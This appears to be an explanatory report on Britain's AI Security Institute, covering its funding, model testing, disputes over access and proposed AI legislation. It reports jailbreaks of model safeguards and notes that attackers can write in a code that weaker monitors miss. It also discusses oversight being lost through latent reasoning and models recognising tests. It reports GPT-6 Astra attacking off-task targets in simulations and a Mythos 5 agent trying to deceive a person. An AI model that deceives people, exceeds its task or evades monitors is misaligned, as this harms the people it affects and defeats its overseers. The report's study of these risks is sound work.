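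The case for urgent safety research holds even without an explosion. If r is only 0.6, research can still become much faster. Even at twice the old pace, the example safeguard at the start of this section would face three new generations of models instead of one.

The September paper asks governments to put auditors inside the leading companies and to make those companies report how much of their research is automated, how fast it is progressing, and where AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. This would reduce reliance on the companies' own measurements. The paper also proposes limits on how fast capabilities may grow and the power to stop dangerous experiments.

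A rule that slows work on one dangerous model may do little to slow the research that leads to the next one. According to OpenAI's records, the company restricted work on GPT-6 Astra in August because of its cyber skills, and within a week it was giving models of that class 59% less computing for one kind of training. Other models took up about 85% of the computing Astra had lost.

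## Has government safety research kept pace with the models?

Since 2023 AISI has largely learned to test new models before the public uses them, sometimes within days. But it has broken through the safeguards of every system it has tested. In September 2026, an American company did not share one of the leading models with it.

### Staff and money

In June 2023 the technology department had about 1,500 civil servants. The Frontier AI Taskforce reported that only one, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a frontier AI researcher, and that he had paused his PhD to take the job. Hogarth (2024) wrote in *AI Safety Institute*, a progress report, that AISI had 23 technical researchers by February 2024 and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. In May 2024 it had just over 30. Two years later it had roughly 100 employees, according to a New York Times article in The Indian Express, though that figure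 probably includes people who do no research.

By then the British government had committed £360 million (about $480 million) to AISI, while its American counterpart, CAISI, was due to receive about $10 million for 2026. The British figure appears to cover several years, but even over six years it would average about $80 million a year, eight times CAISI's 2026 budget. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, or $161 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

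Companies spend far more on building models. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that developing one leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so AISI's $480 million would pay for perhaps one or two.

Testing AI models costs much less than developing them. A typical run through AISI's hardest cyber range costs a few hundred dollars, but building the range took months of expert work. Skilled people are therefore probably scarcer than computing power. AISI pays up to £145,000 a year below the most senior level, and many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

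### What the research has produced

AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year, according to Ilott and Leung in *Our First Year*. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. AISI has also become quick, publishing its findings on Mythos in April 2026, six days after Anthropic announced the model.

AISI's most widely used product may be Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which it released in April 2024. Other governments and some leading developers use it. AISI later added dozens of ready-made tests, and in 2025 it released ControlArena, a library for experiments on keeping AI agents under control. A test can become too easy for newer models, but researchers can run harder tests on the same software, so this part of AISI's early work has carried over well to later models.

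AISI also funds outside research. In February 2026 its Alignment Project chose its first 60 projects, and new partners brought total funding to £27 million, AISI reports. That averages at most £450,000 per project. The researchers have had the money for less than a year, so it is too early to judge the results.

Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks models' safeguards, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the faults his team finds and then report back. Outsiders cannot easily check how many faults the companies have fixed, because AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

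Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, supported AISI when it started. He hoped it would bring hard data to a field he called "rife with wild speculations and methodologically dubious studies".

### Forty times harder to break, and still broken

The roughly 40-fold improvement in safeguards comes from a comparison of two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. AISI's experts tested each system for a universal jailbreak that would make it answer forbidden questions about biology. A jailbreak counted only if it produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

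The experts broke the first system in ten minutes because a publicly known trick still worked on it. The second took them more than seven hours, and they had to invent a new attack.

Two systems are too few to show a trend, and biological misuse is one of the best-defended subjects. AISI found much less progress on other kinds of request, and simple, widely available tricks still worked on some equally recent systems. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness. AISI concluded that the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into them.

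Every system failed partly because an attacker needs to find only one route that the company hasn't blocked. Each layer of safeguards can miss something. For example, an attacker may write in a code that the main model understands but a weaker monitoring model does not.

Users can remove most safeguards from models whose weights are public. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering dangerous material out of the training data worked well for open protein models, but that further training might undo the effect.

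Attack methods have also improved. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That spring, its team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The earlier comparison covered biology, not hacking, so the six-hour result does not show whether safeguards have become stronger or weaker since then.

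Seven hours of expert work will deter most people but not a determined group. Whoever finds a universal jailbreak can also share it, and others can then use it until the company blocks it. Strong safeguards therefore mainly delay misuse. AISI calls the time this gives defenders an "adaptation buffer", similar to OpenAI's "Defender's Window".

### Will AI become harder to oversee?

In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, AISI looked further ahead in a report on how people audit and monitor AI. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit groups. It covers four things that people can watch: a model's internal computations, its written reasoning, its actions, and the messages agents send one another.

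The existing methods largely work on today's models. But they rely on features that future models may lack, and the report lists more than 20 ways oversight could get worse. For example, a monitor can now read the steps a model writes before it answers, but developers could switch to "latent reasoning", in which the model works out its answer internally and writes no steps for the monitor to read.

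The experts disagreed about how likely this switch is, and about whether it would be enough to watch a model's actions and block suspicious ones without reading its reasoning. They also disagreed about "honeypots", staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave. Some doubted that a model's behaviour in a honeypot reveals much about its behaviour in real use.

Interviews are weak evidence of when any of this will happen, but one of the pressures is already measurable, since GPT-6.2 Astra recognised most of the AI Security Institute's tests. According to a summary of the institute's report *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the features oversight depends on.

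Research on this subject came early enough to be useful, because developers can still choose designs that keep a model's reasoning readable. But AISI can only recommend these designs.

### Who decides what AISI can test?

AISI relies on companies' promises for access to their models. By September 2023, Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had committed to giving the Taskforce "deep model access". Two months later, at Bletchley, nine companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release.

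The public cannot easily tell whether the companies have kept their word. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on such tests, Hansard records.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI access to it. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

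On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. If the policy did apply to every new model, it does not always prevent timely British tests, because Britain's AISI had examined GPT-6 Astra before its public release earlier that month.

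Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the Trump administration had "blocked" access for all testers outside the United States. Politico described only a request, and ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to models more widely.

On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so this example did not show that AISI could also test those companies' new models. AISI has since published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The Indian Express reported that Narayan was confident about access but said that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

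AISI's directors warned Burnham that a company may already have used a model internally for months before a pre-release test. A right to test models before release would also miss any model that a company never releases. AISI's researchers do not learn how companies train the leading models, which makes it harder to work out why a model misbehaves.

### Does testing make anyone safer?

Testing a model measures its dangers but does not by itself reduce them. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Narayan as saying in September that "testing is good but clearly insufficient". AISI's best reply is that companies fix the faults it finds, and that this has helped make some jailbreaks much harder.

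The government can also use what it learns about the models to defend itself. In internal exercises, officials used frontier AI to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, which the government then fixed. Narayan said that a separate monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

Testing reduces danger when somebody knows how to fix the faults it finds and has a reason to fix them. It has helped less with agents that break rules to finish a task, because nobody yet knows how to fix that reliably.

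A second criticism is that AISI cannot be independent while it needs the companies' goodwill. It has research partnerships with Microsoft and Google DeepMind, it hires from the companies, and it decides which results to publish. Its record so far is evidence against the idea that it protects them. It has reported that it broke every company's safeguards, that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task in simulations, and that a Mythos 5 agent tried to deceive a real person. Its chair, Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and as of May 2026 it could soon be worth $900 billion.

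Anthropic probably did not withhold Mythos 5.1 to punish AISI for its report on Mythos 5, which came out around the same time, because it withheld the model from everyone outside the United States. The harder problem is that outsiders would not know if AISI had softened or held back a result to stay on good terms with a company. A legal right of access would help more than a larger budget, because AISI could then publish without fear of losing access to the next model.

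Tests can also give people false reassurance. AISI tries to prevent this, and Ilott and Leung wrote that its tests are not "government safety certificates". Other parts of government are less careful. When journalists asked about Mythos 5.1, officials pointed to AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra. A reader could easily have taken that answer as good news about Astra.

On 28 September, after OpenAI had released Astra, AISI reported that the model had carried out attacks in simulations without being asked to. Without AISI, the public might never have learned this. But AISI could not have stopped the release however bad its findings were, and people who don't know that learn very little from hearing that a model was "tested by the government".

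### What Britain proposes to put into law

In November 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to give AISI a legal basis, which they called a critical step towards the "power and independence" it needed. Two years later, AISI still works by voluntary agreement. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* notes that the technology department that founded it no longer exists.

The UK government has added AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services. On 19 October it proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. It will add further rules after consulting industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November.

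Commentators disagree about how much the new clause would do. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Miller, whose company has a commercial interest in monitoring AI agents, thinks it does too little. He says in *Cyber security* that the clause lets the government gather information once a "loss of oversight or control" has caused an incident, but leaves reporting of near misses voluntary. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

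If Miller is right, the clause would help investigators after an attack like the one on Hugging Face but would not give AISI a right to test models before release. In the Lords, Lionel Tarassenko proposed three amendments on legal powers for AISI. Lord Birt wanted a single regulator for cyber security, an idea the government has resisted.

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. It identifies ten gaps in British law, including no legal right of access to models, weak controls on their use inside companies, and no compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses.

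The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could demand independent checks of companies' safety claims, pause risky training and forbid a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, and AISI would supply the evidence. With a separate regulator, companies' engineers may speak more freely to AISI because it could not ban their products.

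Such a law would work best on models that companies want to sell in Britain, since a company that refused a test could lose access to the British market. It would have much less effect on a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. A British regulator would also struggle to stop an American company from training a dangerous model in the United States, or to make it share one that the White House wanted to keep in the country.
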